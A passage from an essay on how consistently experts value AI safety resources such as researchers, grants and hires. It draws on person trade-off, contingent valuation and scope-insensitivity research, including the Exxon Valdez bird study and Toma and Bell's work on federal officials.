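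The σ in the model also serves as an inconsistency score. Five of the six researchers scored between 0.86 and 1.04. Yagudin's score of 0.87 means that a typical answer is off by a factor of about 2.4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, someone with that score would produce a gap of twelvefold or more in about 15% of loops of four comparisons, so Yagudin's contradiction was larger than usual but not extraordinary.

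Leech scored 2.22, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of nine. When Moss removed four of Leech's 36 answers, the score fell to about 0.87, so a few outlying answers caused most of the inconsistency. Rounding could account for part of the rest. The first six ratios in Leech's data are all powers of ten, and someone who rounded every ratio to the nearest power of ten would score about 0.66 even if their underlying rates were perfectly consistent.

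Fourteen well-chosen comparisons would have been enough to value all 15 documents, but they could not have revealed any inconsistency. The extra comparisons reveal errors and help average them out. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) sets out which patterns of comparisons guarantee that the estimates approach the true values as more data comes in. Even with 36 answers, the 95% confidence interval for Leech's value of Shannon's paper ran from 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference document. Pooling all six researchers narrowed it to between 44 and 10,740.

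### Which way the errors lean

More comparisons help only if people err in both directions. Research on health suggests that they often err in one.

Health economists use an indifference question called the person trade-off, which asks how many people treated for one condition would be as good as a given number treated for another. These answers should also be consistent when multiplied together. Ubel and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, asked economics students such questions. Treatments that students valued as ten times more beneficial in one scenario were a hundred times more beneficial according to their answers in others.

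In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade‐off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) had 44 master's students compare all ten pairs of five health states, one of which was fatal. They kept the 39 students who were willing to make trade-offs and ranked the states consistently. None met even a minimum standard of multiplicative consistency. It did not help to compare states of similar severity, to leave out the prevention of death as the reference, or to raise the number of patients in the reference group from 10 to 100.

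Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade‐off method and the transitivity principle*, asked members of the public to choose between patients of different ages. Very few individuals gave consistent ratios. After Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded people whose rankings contradicted themselves, the average ratios were consistent, apparently because individual errors cancelled out.

Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked 20 people how many times as bad one disability was as another, and got inconsistent answers. On average, people rated blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these rates makes blindness in one eye 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but the direct comparison gave 0.106, more than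 four times as much. People who compare two very different things directly seem to rate them too close together. Yagudin's direct answer of 33 instead of 400 fits this pattern.

If researchers share this habit, the range of their scales depends on how many comparisons the questions use to get from the worst document to the best. Someone who said "ten times" for every pair of neighbouring documents would spread 15 documents over 14 orders of magnitude. The same person might say "a thousand times" if asked to compare the best and worst directly. A least-squares fit would give a compromise between these answers, but we couldn't tell from the data which was closer to the truth.

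Baron and colleagues think the health results are inconsistent because people fix on one condition and adjust too little for how the other differs. Some researchers, including Ubel, have suggested a more charitable explanation, that people want to give all patients a fair chance of treatment, or to treat the worst-off first, and so pay less attention to the exact severity of each condition. But Baron and colleagues found much the same inconsistency when they asked only how bad the conditions were, which didn't involve deciding whom to treat. People could just as easily adjust too little when comparing research papers.

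A person trade-off can also fail because value does not simply add up. Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, identified the assumptions the method needs and found only limited support for them in an experiment. The most common version assumes that health gains add up, so that two moderate improvements for two people are as good as one large improvement for one of them. Suppose an AI safety funder thinks that one researcher is as good as ten journalists and one journalist is as good as ten podcasts. The researcher is as good as 100 podcasts only if the tenth journalist and the hundredth podcast add as much as the first ones did. A funder who doubts this can reasonably give a different figure. This does not explain Yagudin's inconsistencies, because each question in the document experiment compared the values of two single documents.

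### Showing people the contradiction

Baron and colleagues also tried to correct the inconsistency. They interviewed 22 people, showed them where their answers conflicted, and asked whether they could make the numbers agree and still express their true opinions. Nearly everyone was willing to try. The average size of the inconsistency in person trade-offs fell from 1.06 to 0.46 on a logarithmic measure where 0 is perfect consistency. In another experiment, with 60 students, training on one kind of question also made answers to an untrained kind somewhat more consistent.

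Different methods also agreed better with one another after the checks, apparently because people lowered their ratings on one scale that had been giving very high figures. The better agreement suggests that people were getting closer to what they really thought, but becoming more consistent in their ratios did not appear to contribute to it. Someone can make 2 × 100 × 2 match their direct answer by changing any of the four numbers, and they can't tell from the arithmetic which one was wrong.

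Jonas Moss advises people to judge each pair afresh rather than aim for consistency, and to let the regression combine their answers. If someone works out each answer from earlier ones, the result depends on the order of the questions, and the answers contain less independent information. Baron and colleagues' method is compatible with this advice, because they collected a full set of answers before pointing out any conflicts. A survey of AI safety experts could do the same, and keep both the original and revised answers.

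Checking the answers would also catch people who get a question backwards. Five of the 31 people who filled in the written version of Baron and colleagues' questionnaire consistently gave numbers below the standard when the right answer had to be above it. In the interviews, one correction stopped this. A few extra questions could also have exposed the reversed answers in the 2017 leader survey.

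### Nine grants, two methods

For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (September 2022), Sempere asked six people to value the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. The grants included $100,000 for AI Impacts and $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants were friends or colleagues of his who knew something about AI safety, and four had taken part in his earlier experiment on documents. He asked them to estimate in hindsight how much difference each grant had made, and to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

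Five of the participants did this in two ways. One was the app, which now accepted ranges. The other was a tree of comparisons, in which participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with "one year of Paul Christiano's work" (Christiano is a well-known alignment researcher). Both methods together took 20 to 40 minutes.

Two ranges that express the same person's belief about the same grant should be nearly identical, but in 19 of 45 cases they did not overlap. One participant's ranges did not overlap for one grant, and another's did not overlap for six of the nine. The result surprised Sempere very much.

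The ranges may have been too narrow. Many covered only about one order of magnitude, perhaps because participants were unsure whether to give a range for a grant's actual value or for its average expected value. The calculations could also explain part of the mismatch, because some participants thought that a grant might have done harm, and Sempere combined the app's answers with a geometric mean, which cannot handle negative numbers. Even so, a funder who used only one of the methods would not have known that the other would give a different answer.

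The participants then compared their two sets of estimates and settled on a best guess. One of them assigned 71% of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the next best grant. Others also thought a single grant accounted for most of the value, and there were several grants that most participants considered close to worthless.

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, all six ranges included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where the nine grants add up to about 100. But some ranges were so wide that they could overlap without the participants agreeing on much. One ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54.

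Sempere considered whether the participants agreed because they had learned from one another or because they had given in to social pressure. A commenter on the document experiment had expected discussion to help because people often disagree when one of them knows an important fact that the others don't, such as how few buyers of a famous book have read it. Sharing such facts should bring estimates together for a good reason. But the commenter also warned that some people are more persuasive or have higher status than others, and these participants already knew and respected one another.

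One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, but gave a range for the Oxford grant that overlapped with everyone else's. This is slight evidence of learning, since the participant faced no pressure in person. However, they could have seen in the notes which answer the group preferred. A fairer test would be to give a new group the facts from the discussion without anyone's estimates. If they reached similar values, learning would be the better explanation. Sempere suggested the simpler check of having a separate group make independent estimates, and meanwhile regarded the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy.

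The form of the question had also changed. After the discussion, participants divided about 100 units of value between the grants, which some found easier than comparing pairs. Nobody repeated the two original methods. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that discussion brings different people's estimates closer together, but no evidence on whether it makes each person's own estimates more consistent.

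The experiment involved six people who spent two to three hours each, which is too small a sample to show how often AI safety experts in general would contradict themselves. For important decisions, Sempere recommended spending more time and modelling how each project leads to its results.

### One trained researcher as the unit

Scott Alexander put many more goods on one scale in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which he posted on 21 August 2024. He received 61 answers from readers with experience in AI alignment and discarded 11, mostly for failing a comprehension question. Since a dollar means different things to people who manage different amounts of money, he asked everyone to value the goods in technical alignment researchers. The unit was one extra graduate of typical quality from a programme like MATS.

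One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer works out at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander rounded this to $100,000 and warned that it came from a wide range of estimates.

A commenter familiar with MATS noted that $100,000 was four to five times what it cost to add one person to a cohort. Another replied that this did not show that MATS should get more money, because the last person admitted is worse than the typical one. They added that many applicants have already spent hundreds of hours on the subject, often with help from institutions that others fund. The first commenter thought the drop in quality was small, because mentors at MATS choose fellows by different criteria and rarely compete for the same people.

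Readers soon divided the medians by one another and got some strange results:

- It takes 93 typical policy staff, or four and a third extraordinary ones, to improve US AI policy by 5 percentage points.
- One academic who works on technical AI safety is worth five typical technical researchers.
- An extraordinary technical researcher is worth one and two-thirds entire new organisations.
- An AI journalist is worth 1.2 technical researchers and 1.7 typical policy staff.

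One commenter objected most strongly to the value respondents gave to US policy. According to the medians, the 5-point improvement was worth about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos or 13 technical academics. The commenter thought this was far too low for a government that has a $6 trillion budget and can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. They suspected that the respondents overrated their own community.

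Someone else pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. The disagreement also depended on the meaning of 5 points, which Alexander had defined as moving US policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the outcomes a respondent thought possible. After seeing the definition, another reader who expected little difference between those percentiles preferred the 32.5 video makers.

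The strange ratios do not show that anyone contradicted themselves. Every respondent compared every good with the same unit, so there was only one way to work out each person's rate between journalists and policy staff, and no second answer that could conflict with it. It is even possible that no respondent believed the ratios. Suppose three people value a journalist at 1, 10 and 30 researchers, and a think tank at 2, 20 and 3. The median values are 10 researchers for a journalist and 3 for a think tank, so a journalist seems to be worth more than three think tanks. But two of the three people value a think tank at twice as much as a journalist.

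David Moss of Rethink Priorities looked for groups of related answers in the individual responses, leaving out two questions that Alexander had added partway through. He found that people who placed a high value on one kind of policy work tended to value other policy work and think tanks highly too. Outreach and technical work formed similar groups. He found this reassuring because it suggested that the answers meant something, though not that they were correct. Random answers would not produce such groups, but they would also appear if people overvalued all policy work tenfold, so they are little evidence of whether $125,000 is the right price for a researcher.

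### Comparing answers to different questions

The published results of the leader surveys allow a few rough checks of the same kind. One uses the median annual discount rates from the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, which were 16% for donations and 41% for hires.

Together, the two rates imply that the price of a hire would fall by about 18% a year. Suppose a hire today is worth $1 million in donations today. At 41%, the same hire a year from now is worth $1 million divided by 1.41, or about $709,000 of today's donations. At 16%, that equals about $823,000 of next year's donations. After three years, the price would be $557,000.

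A leader could consistently believe this if, for example, an early hire can train and manage later ones, so that the benefits of a hire grow faster than those of money, or if the organisation expects to find good staff more easily in future. The urgency of AI doesn't explain it alone, because urgency should make an early donation more valuable too. 80,000 Hours also thought that some leaders had misread the question about hires. If so, the 41% is too high and the fall in price isn't real.

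The medians also don't show that any particular leader expected an 18% fall. The median answers on donations and hires may have come from different people, and the answers varied widely. A leader at the 90th percentile for donations (65%) and the 10th for hires (12%) would expect the price of a hire to rise by 47% a year.

A reader did a similar check on Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey. On average, leaders valued a senior person joining the community at $7.3 million, but getting their first choice for a senior role instead of their second at only $455,278. At those rates, one senior person joining is worth as much as getting the first choice in about 16 roles, or 161 years of work at ten years per role. For junior hires, the reader got 40 roles, using a figure of $50,737 for the first choice over the second. Using the mean of $88,737, which Rethink Priorities also gives, the result is 23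 roles, or 69 years at three years each.

Rethink Priorities replied that it had instead divided by the value of filling the role at all, and got a ratio of about five, which is a plausible number of jobs. That ratio matches the senior figures, but for junior hires the means of $2,037,500 and $272,222 give 7.5. Rethink Priorities added that people may become much more productive after their first role and may also do good outside their jobs. The reader was not convinced, because an organisation that loses its first choice can usually hire somebody else.

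Both calculations leave out what happens to the runner-up, who would otherwise have got the job. The runner-up may take a job at another organisation, whose own runner-up then moves on in turn, and the community gains the difference between the candidates at every step. If there were three such steps, each worth $455,278, a senior person would add about $1.37 million per role, and $7.3 million would correspond to between five and six roles. The dollars may also differ in value, because the questions about roles concerned money for the leader's own organisation, while the question about joining concerned money for the whole community, which might achieve more or less with it.

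Checking group averages can thus show that a set of published figures needs explaining, and it may expose a question that many people misread. A mismatch between medians or ordinary means cannot show that an individual leader was inconsistent, because these averages do not have to multiply through even when every leader's rates do. Geometric means would be more useful because they are consistent whenever the same leaders answer every question and each leader is consistent. If the same leaders answered every question, a mismatch would therefore prove that at least one of them was inconsistent. A match would not prove that they were all consistent, since errors can cancel out, as they seem to have done in Dolan and Tsuchiya's study.

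The individual answers would be better still, but 80,000 Hours could not share them for privacy reasons. Alexander published the answers he collected, without names, but they contain no loops to check because he asked for only one comparison per good.

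## Do the answers change with the quantity being valued?

An expert whose tradeoff rates are consistent when multiplied together may still give nearly the same figure for one researcher as for a hundred. We cannot check for this in the leader surveys, because 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities asked for the value of people one at a time. A funder who scaled Rethink Priorities' suggested budget of $2 million for recruiting one junior person a year to $20 million for ten would be assuming that leaders would have given a figure ten times as high if asked about ten people.

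Economists and psychologists have argued about this assumption since the 1980s, mostly in relation to contingent valuation surveys of the public. In the best-known experiments, the values people stated rose far less than the quantities being valued. Government officials whose job is to assess programmes have since shown a similar tendency.

### How a contingent valuation survey works

Some people would pay to protect a wilderness that they will never visit, and that perhaps no one will. Economists call this passive-use value, and Carson's *Contingent Valuation* (2012) explains that market choices generally don't reveal it. After an oil spill, a court can calculate a fishing fleet's losses from the smaller catch and the price of fish. The spill may also matter to someone a thousand miles away who cares about the dead seabirds, but it doesn't change what that person buys or sells.

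Contingent valuation tries to measure that loss by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes the usual procedure. An interviewer explains what damage an accident could do and presents a hypothetical government programme that would prevent it. The respondent may then name the most they would pay for the programme, answer yes or no to a series of prices, or vote on a single price as if in a referendum. In a referendum survey, randomly chosen groups vote on different prices, and the analyst estimates average willingness to pay from how quickly support falls as the price rises.

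The total value is the average multiplied by the number of households. With 100 million households, an average of $30 comes to $3 billion, so a difference of a few dollars per household can change what a polluter owes by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In the same year a US appeals court upheld rules that let public trustees claim compensation for lost passive-use value if they could measure it reliably. Exxon expected the government to present a contingent valuation estimate. Within a couple of weeks of the spill, it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute, who later tested whether such estimates were valid.

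The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing this kind of damage. NOAA asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use.

The panel concluded that good surveys could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court, which would weigh them alongside other evidence. It recommended that surveys interview people in person, ask about willingness to pay as a referendum question, and remind respondents what else the money could buy. It also advised designers who had a choice to pick the option that gave the lower value, since people tend to overstate what they would pay.

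The panel would judge a survey's findings unreliable if many people refused to answer, misunderstood the task, disbelieved the scenario or could not explain their votes by the programme's cost or value. It would also judge them unreliable if the answers responded inadequately to the size of the damage. The panel set this condition because nobody can check passive-use values against real purchases, so the answers should at least be internally consistent.

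The surveys of effective altruism leaders depart from this advice by asking open-ended questions about compensation. Arrow and colleagues expected answers to open-ended questions to be erratic and biased. People rarely have to put a dollar value on a public good, so small details of the question can sway them, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without facing any consequences. The panel also preferred to ask about willingness to pay because people are more likely to exaggerate the compensation they need than what they would pay.

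### The same price for a hundred times as many birds

One of the Exxon-funded experiments did more than any other to put the size condition into the panel's report. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in two Atlanta malls what they would pay for a programme to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read that the programme would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

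The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups, each with more than 280 people. The answers varied a lot, so the true average for the largest programme could be anywhere from about $21 lower to $37 higher than for the smallest. Even if it were $37 higher, people would be paying only 46% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

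The shoppers' similar answers may be more reasonable than they seem, because the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the species' survival rather than the number of birds killed could reasonably see little difference. The panel took this objection seriously but did not think it settled the matter. If saving the first 2,000 birds is worth $80, it is hard to see why saving another 198,000 should be worth almost nothing.

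Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, varied how broad the good was instead of its quantity. In a telephone survey, they asked one group what they would pay for better environmental services in general, a second for better disaster preparedness, and a third for better rescue equipment and personnel. The first two groups then said how much of their total should go to the narrower goods.

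| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | not asked | not asked |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | not asked |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

The first figure in each column is the group's answer to its opening question. People offered almost as much for rescue equipment as others did for environmental services as a whole. The equipment's average value was about $123 when people priced it alone, but $14 when they priced it as part of a larger total. Kahneman and Knetsch called this effect embedding. A researcher's value could shift in the same way if some leaders priced the researcher alone and others first priced the whole field of AI safety and then divided up the total.

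Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit two explanations of why people's valuations change little with quantity. Kahneman and Knetsch thought that people were buying moral satisfaction, or a "warm glow", which costs about the same whatever the size of the good cause. The other explanation is that people set aside a fixed budget for each kind of cause.

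Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) offer another possible explanation in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* They argue that respondents in these surveys use money to express how strongly they feel, as jurors do when they set punitive damages. A picture of one bird covered in oil can produce that feeling as well as the thought of a hundred thousand can. If leaders answer this way, $1 million for a researcher may mainly mean that they consider AI safety research very important, and they might give a similar figure for ten.

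### The adding-up test

In *Contingent Valuation* (1994), the economists Diamond and Hausman argued that the values people give in a survey for the parts should add up to the value they give for the whole. This is a stricter test than whether people will pay more for a larger quantity.

Suppose a survey asks three groups about two polluted lakes. One group values cleaning the first lake. Another is told that the first lake is already clean and values cleaning the second. A third values cleaning both. If the average answers are $90, $80 and $100, the survey passes the ordinary scope test, because people will pay more for two lakes than for one. But the two separate steps add up to $170, while the group asked about both lakes gave $100. Someone could defend either total, depending on how they divided the question.

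This test allows for diminishing value, so people can value the second lake much less than the first and still pass. If the first lake is worth $60 to them and the second is worth $40 once the first is clean, the total should be $100. The second group has to be told that the first lake is already clean, because two lakes that people value separately at $60 each may be worth less than $120 together.

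Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed, and concluded that existing methods were unsuitable for assessing damages or for comparing the costs and benefits of public policies. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) still thought that respondents were essentially inventing their answers on the spot. He thought insensitivity to quantity was probably the hardest of the method's problems to solve, and wanted the surveys to have "zero weight" in public decisions until those problems were solved.

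The OECD notes that Hausman also, controversially, defends using experts to value such goods. If experts are to replace the public, their valuations need to respond to quantity better than the public's do.

### How much should the values rise?

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) accepts that survey answers can fail to change with the quantity being valued, but he blames poor surveys rather than an inability to value public goods. He counted more than 30 experiments that had compared separate groups, although Diamond and Hausman had written that they knew of no such tests apart from Kahneman's and Exxon's.

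Respondents may value something other than what the researcher intended. If a survey offers to buy a habitat to protect two of its five endangered species, people may reason that the purchase will save all five. They may also doubt that a large programme will work. In a second Exxon-funded experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, people would pay about as much to prevent only small oil spills as to prevent all of them, but Carson points out that the programme described in the survey had a lower chance of stopping the large ones. He also thought that people in Kahneman and Knetsch's first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness.

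Carson's reanalyses of his critics' data show how much the conclusion depends on the standard applied. Peter Diamond and colleagues had asked separate groups about protecting three wilderness areas of 0.7 to 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference between the answers, but their test ignored which areas were larger. When Carson and a colleague related the answers to acreage, they found that people would pay significantly more for larger areas. The difference was even clearer between one of the areas, which people valued at an average of $28.54, and all 57 wilderness areas together, which they valued at $78.90.

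This rules out complete insensitivity, but people would pay less than three times as much for about ten times the land, since the single area made up about 10% of the total acreage. Carson considers the result a success because economic theory predicts only that the value should rise, though a critic who expected a nearly tenfold rise would call it a failure.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning as they answered, and found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed the logarithms of the answers, which reduced the influence of a few very high ones, and found that they rose significantly with the number of birds. In his fitted line, the answers roughly double between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. Carson concedes that the original mall survey probably does support the critics.

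Some surveys have found that answers respond much more strongly to quantity. Loomis, Hanemann and colleagues (1991), in *Willingness to Pay to Protect Wetlands and Reduce Wildlife Contamination*, report that Californians would pay $154 a year to stop wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley from shrinking from 85,000 acres to 27,000, and $254 to expand them to 125,000. Relative to a baseline of 27,000 acres, the larger programme protects 1.69 times as much land, and people would pay 1.65 times as much for it. People who valued both programmes in the same interview could have compared them, which would have made it easier to keep their answers in proportion.

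Carson also cites the range of values in different surveys, from an average of $0.65 among Florida fishermen for a plan to allow larger catches of one fish to $5,000 among patients for an arthritis treatment. This range disproves the claim, which he attributes to some critics, that every survey produces about $30, but it shows only that people value different kinds of good differently. Leaders did the same when they valued senior hires above junior ones. Neither result is evidence that a leader would give different values to ten junior hires and a hundred.

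Carson objects to the adding-up test because it relies on strong assumptions about people's preferences. In the simplest economic model, people would pay the same to clean the second lake whether they had paid for the first or had it cleaned for free. Other economists have shown that under some equally standard assumptions, the values need not add up exactly. A $10 gap between the parts and the whole would therefore prove little, but a $70 gap on a total of $100 would be harder to explain for a household that spends only a tiny part of its income on lakes.

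Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in a foreword to its 2010 edition that finding a response to scope was still difficult. He considered showing people a single quantity a demanding test, because shoppers in real markets can compare alternatives. Surveys that let people compare several versions of a programme have often found more sensitivity to scope, but Boyle cites evidence that they may also overstate how much people would actually pay. A survey that gets the ratios between quantities right may therefore still get the dollar amounts wrong.

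Both sides now accept that people's survey answers can change with the quantity being valued, and defenders say that they do in most studies. The two sides still disagree about how much the answers should change, because a survey that asks each person only one question rarely shows how quickly additional units of the good lose value to that person.

### Policymakers and programme impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, who resemble grantmakers much more than shoppers do. Their work involved producing, interpreting or acting on evidence about programmes, and most held senior positions. Many knew they had been chosen for their experience with evidence, which should have encouraged them to take the numbers seriously.

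Each official read about six hypothetical programmes, such as a community service for people with Alzheimer's disease. Each description gave the number of people the programme would reach, how long its effects would last, and whether it affected a final outcome or only a step towards one, such as clicks on an advertisement. If it was only a step, the description also gave the rate at which that step led to the final outcome. Toma and Bell multiplied these figures to get the total years of benefit across everyone reached. They randomly varied the figures so that some versions of a programme had 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much impact as the weakest version. The officials chose the highest cost at which they would fund each programme, from options ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

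Toma and Bell measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in value for each 1% change in impact. If V is the value and I is the impact, an elasticity of β means that

V₂ / V₁ = (I₂ / I₁)^β

An elasticity of 1 means that values rise in proportion to impact, and 0 means that they do not change. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.47, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. They responded even less to the number of people reached (0.24). They responded most to how long the effects lasted (0.58), perhaps because days and years are easy to picture.

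Toma and Bell then repeated the experiment with 500 members of the US public. The public's elasticity was 0.21, lower than in the original experiment, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). A post on the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* nevertheless describes the public as markedly less sensitive. For the number of people reached, the closest parallel to the number of birds or researchers, the public had the higher elasticity of the two groups, at 0.32, but that difference could also be due to chance.

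| Respondents | What increases tenfold | Value is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta shoppers | Birds saved | 1.05 |
| Respondents in the wilderness survey | Land protected | 2.8 |
| US officials | People reached | 1.7 |
| US public | People reached | 2.1 |

The figure for birds is the small rise between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, spread evenly over two tenfold steps. If answers were proportional to the quantity, every row would show 10.

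The officials could have had good reasons for a low elasticity. A new programme may bring political benefits that do not depend on its size, and a department cannot spend more than its budget. Toma and Bell therefore tested two aids that left the facts unchanged. One showed two versions of a programme side by side, which raised the elasticity from 0.33 to 0.59. The other displayed the annual cost per person helped next to each price, which raised it to 0.53. If the officials' original answers had reflected only their preferences, these aids should not have changed them so much. Toma and Bell conclude that the officials found it hard to turn the evidence into a dollar value.

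The cost calculator is better evidence for this than the side-by-side display. The NOAA panel had warned against showing one person several sizes of damage, because this could force people to give different answers without making them realistic. Officials who saw two versions together reliably gave more to the better one, but distinguished less between versions that were 10, 100 and 1,000 times weaker. They seem to have noticed which programme was better without fully working out by how much.

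Both aids worked mainly by lowering the values officials gave to weak programmes, and they hardly changed the values of the strongest ones. For a funder, this suggests that unaided judgment is most likely to overvalue small projects, at least compared with the same person's judgment when aided. Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive when they later judged a programme without one.

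Experience may make officials' valuations more responsive to impact. Officials who judged programmes from their own policy area had an elasticity about 0.19 higher than the others, and those who felt more certain of their answers also responded more to impact. But officials were not randomly assigned to familiar programmes. Most of those who judged familiar programmes had been recruited by evidence specialists in their agencies, so they may have been better at such judgments anyway. Taking longer to answer made no detectable difference.

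Officials also differed widely from one another. The most sensitive quarter gave values roughly in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave almost the same value to programmes whose impact differed a thousandfold. Some of this variation is chance, since each official made only six assessments. Still, an average of 0.33 does not mean that every expert has this problem to the same degree.

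The officials made quick judgments about imaginary programmes, and only 13% of those invited completed the survey. Real funding decisions can take months and involve several people, which could make the elasticity higher than in the survey. But the experiment put the important figures in three bullet points, which could have raised the elasticity it measured.

### One, ten or a hundred researchers

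A survey could test AI safety leaders in the same way by randomly dividing them into three groups. One group would state the value of adding 1 researcher to the field, another the value of adding 10, and the third the value of adding 100. Every group would get the same description of the researchers' ability, their start date and the current size of the field. No group would see how many researchers the others were asked about.

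Diminishing returns should make the hundredth researcher worth less than the first, but probably not by much. Suppose that each doubling of the field is equally valuable, which is a fairly steep decline. The value of adding n researchers to a field of F people is then proportional to

ln(1 + n/F)

The table shows the value of each group of researchers as a multiple of the value of one researcher. The last column uses the elasticity of 0.24 that officials showed for the number of people reached.

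| Researchers added | Field of 1,000 | Field of 100 | Elasticity of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 95 | 70 | 3 |

If returns diminish logarithmically, adding 100 researchers to a field of 1,000 should be worth about 95 times as much as adding one. The ratio would be as low as three only if the field started with about an eighth of a researcher.

A leader could still have good reasons for a lower ratio. There may not be enough mentors or managers for a hundred newcomers at once, so the survey should specify whether the new researchers come with that support. It should also specify where they will work, because returns can fall much faster in one small team than in the whole field.

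The ratio could also exceed 100, because a team can take on projects that one person cannot. Another possible reason is that leaders think about the most likely outcome instead of the average. If one researcher in a hundred produces nearly all the value, a single addition will probably achieve very little, but a hundred have a 63% chance of including at least one exceptional person. These leaders would give one researcher a very low value and a hundred a much higher one, even though the average value per researcher is the same in both cases.

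Money has diminishing returns too. An organisation that pays for researchers out of a $5 million budget has to give up something more important with each extra dollar it spends, and it cannot pay $100 million. Its answers would therefore rise less than proportionally with the number of researchers, even if every researcher were equally valuable. If it were instead compensated for going without them, each extra dollar would do less good than the last, so its answers would rise more than proportionally. To avoid both effects, the survey could express the money as donations to a fund so large that even the highest answer would barely change the value of a dollar.

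If leaders turned out to be as insensitive to quantity as the officials, a funder could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of their answers it used. Suppose they valued one researcher at $1 million and a hundred at $3 million, which would make the other 99 worth about $20,000 each. MATS adds people to the field at a cost of $51,000 each. Going by the first answer, adding a person is worth far more than it costs, but going by the second, a grant to add a hundred people would cost over $2 million more than it was worth.

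Insensitivity to money would distort rates as well. In Scott Alexander's survey, the median respondent considered $1 million for a good grantmaker as valuable as eight researchers, or $125,000 each. If the question had offered $10 million and responses had an elasticity of 0.33, the median answer would have been about 17 researchers instead of the proportional 80. The rate would then have been roughly $580,000 per researcher, more than four times as high, solely because the question used a larger sum. Alexander asked everyone about the same sum, so his data cannot show whether respondents were insensitive in this way.

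A small survey could detect a problem of this size. If answers about one, ten and a hundred researchers varied as much as the 2018 answers about senior hires, surveying 27 leaders would measure the elasticity to within about 0.3. That is enough to tell 0.3 from 1, but telling 0.8 from 1 would take around 130 leaders, several times as many as 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities surveyed.

### How leaders differ from the public

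Leaders have some advantages over the people in the bird study. A shopper in Atlanta had probably never thought about ponds of waste oil and had to trust the questionnaire's description. The head of a research organisation knows what researchers do, how hard they are to find and what happens when one leaves. Numeracy may also help, since people in Toma and Bell's public sample who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more sensitive to impact.

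Leaders also have less excuse for answers that barely change with quantity. Whether 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000 depends partly on what a person cares about, and an economist has no grounds to correct someone who cares only about the species. But if a leader thinks each researcher would reduce AI risk by about the same amount, personal preference can't explain why the leader values a hundred researchers only three times as much as one.

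Still, leaders who know the field well may have little practice at valuing resources in different quantities. They usually decide whether to hire the next person or fund the next project, so they seldom have to compare one researcher with a hundred. Federal officials regularly work with evidence about programmes of very different sizes, yet when impact rose a thousandfold, the value they assigned rose only about tenfold. Unless someone shows that leaders do better, a funder who wants to know the value of a hundred researchers should ask about a hundred directly and compare the answer with a hundred times the value of one.

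## How far do starting numbers and wording move the answers?

An expert's tradeoff rate should change when the number of researchers changes, but not because the expert saw another number first or because a survey worded the same choice differently. Psychologists have shown that both can change people's answers, though later experiments have often found smaller effects. Some of these cues were present when leaders and researchers gave their rates for AI safety work.

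### Orderly answers at an arbitrary level

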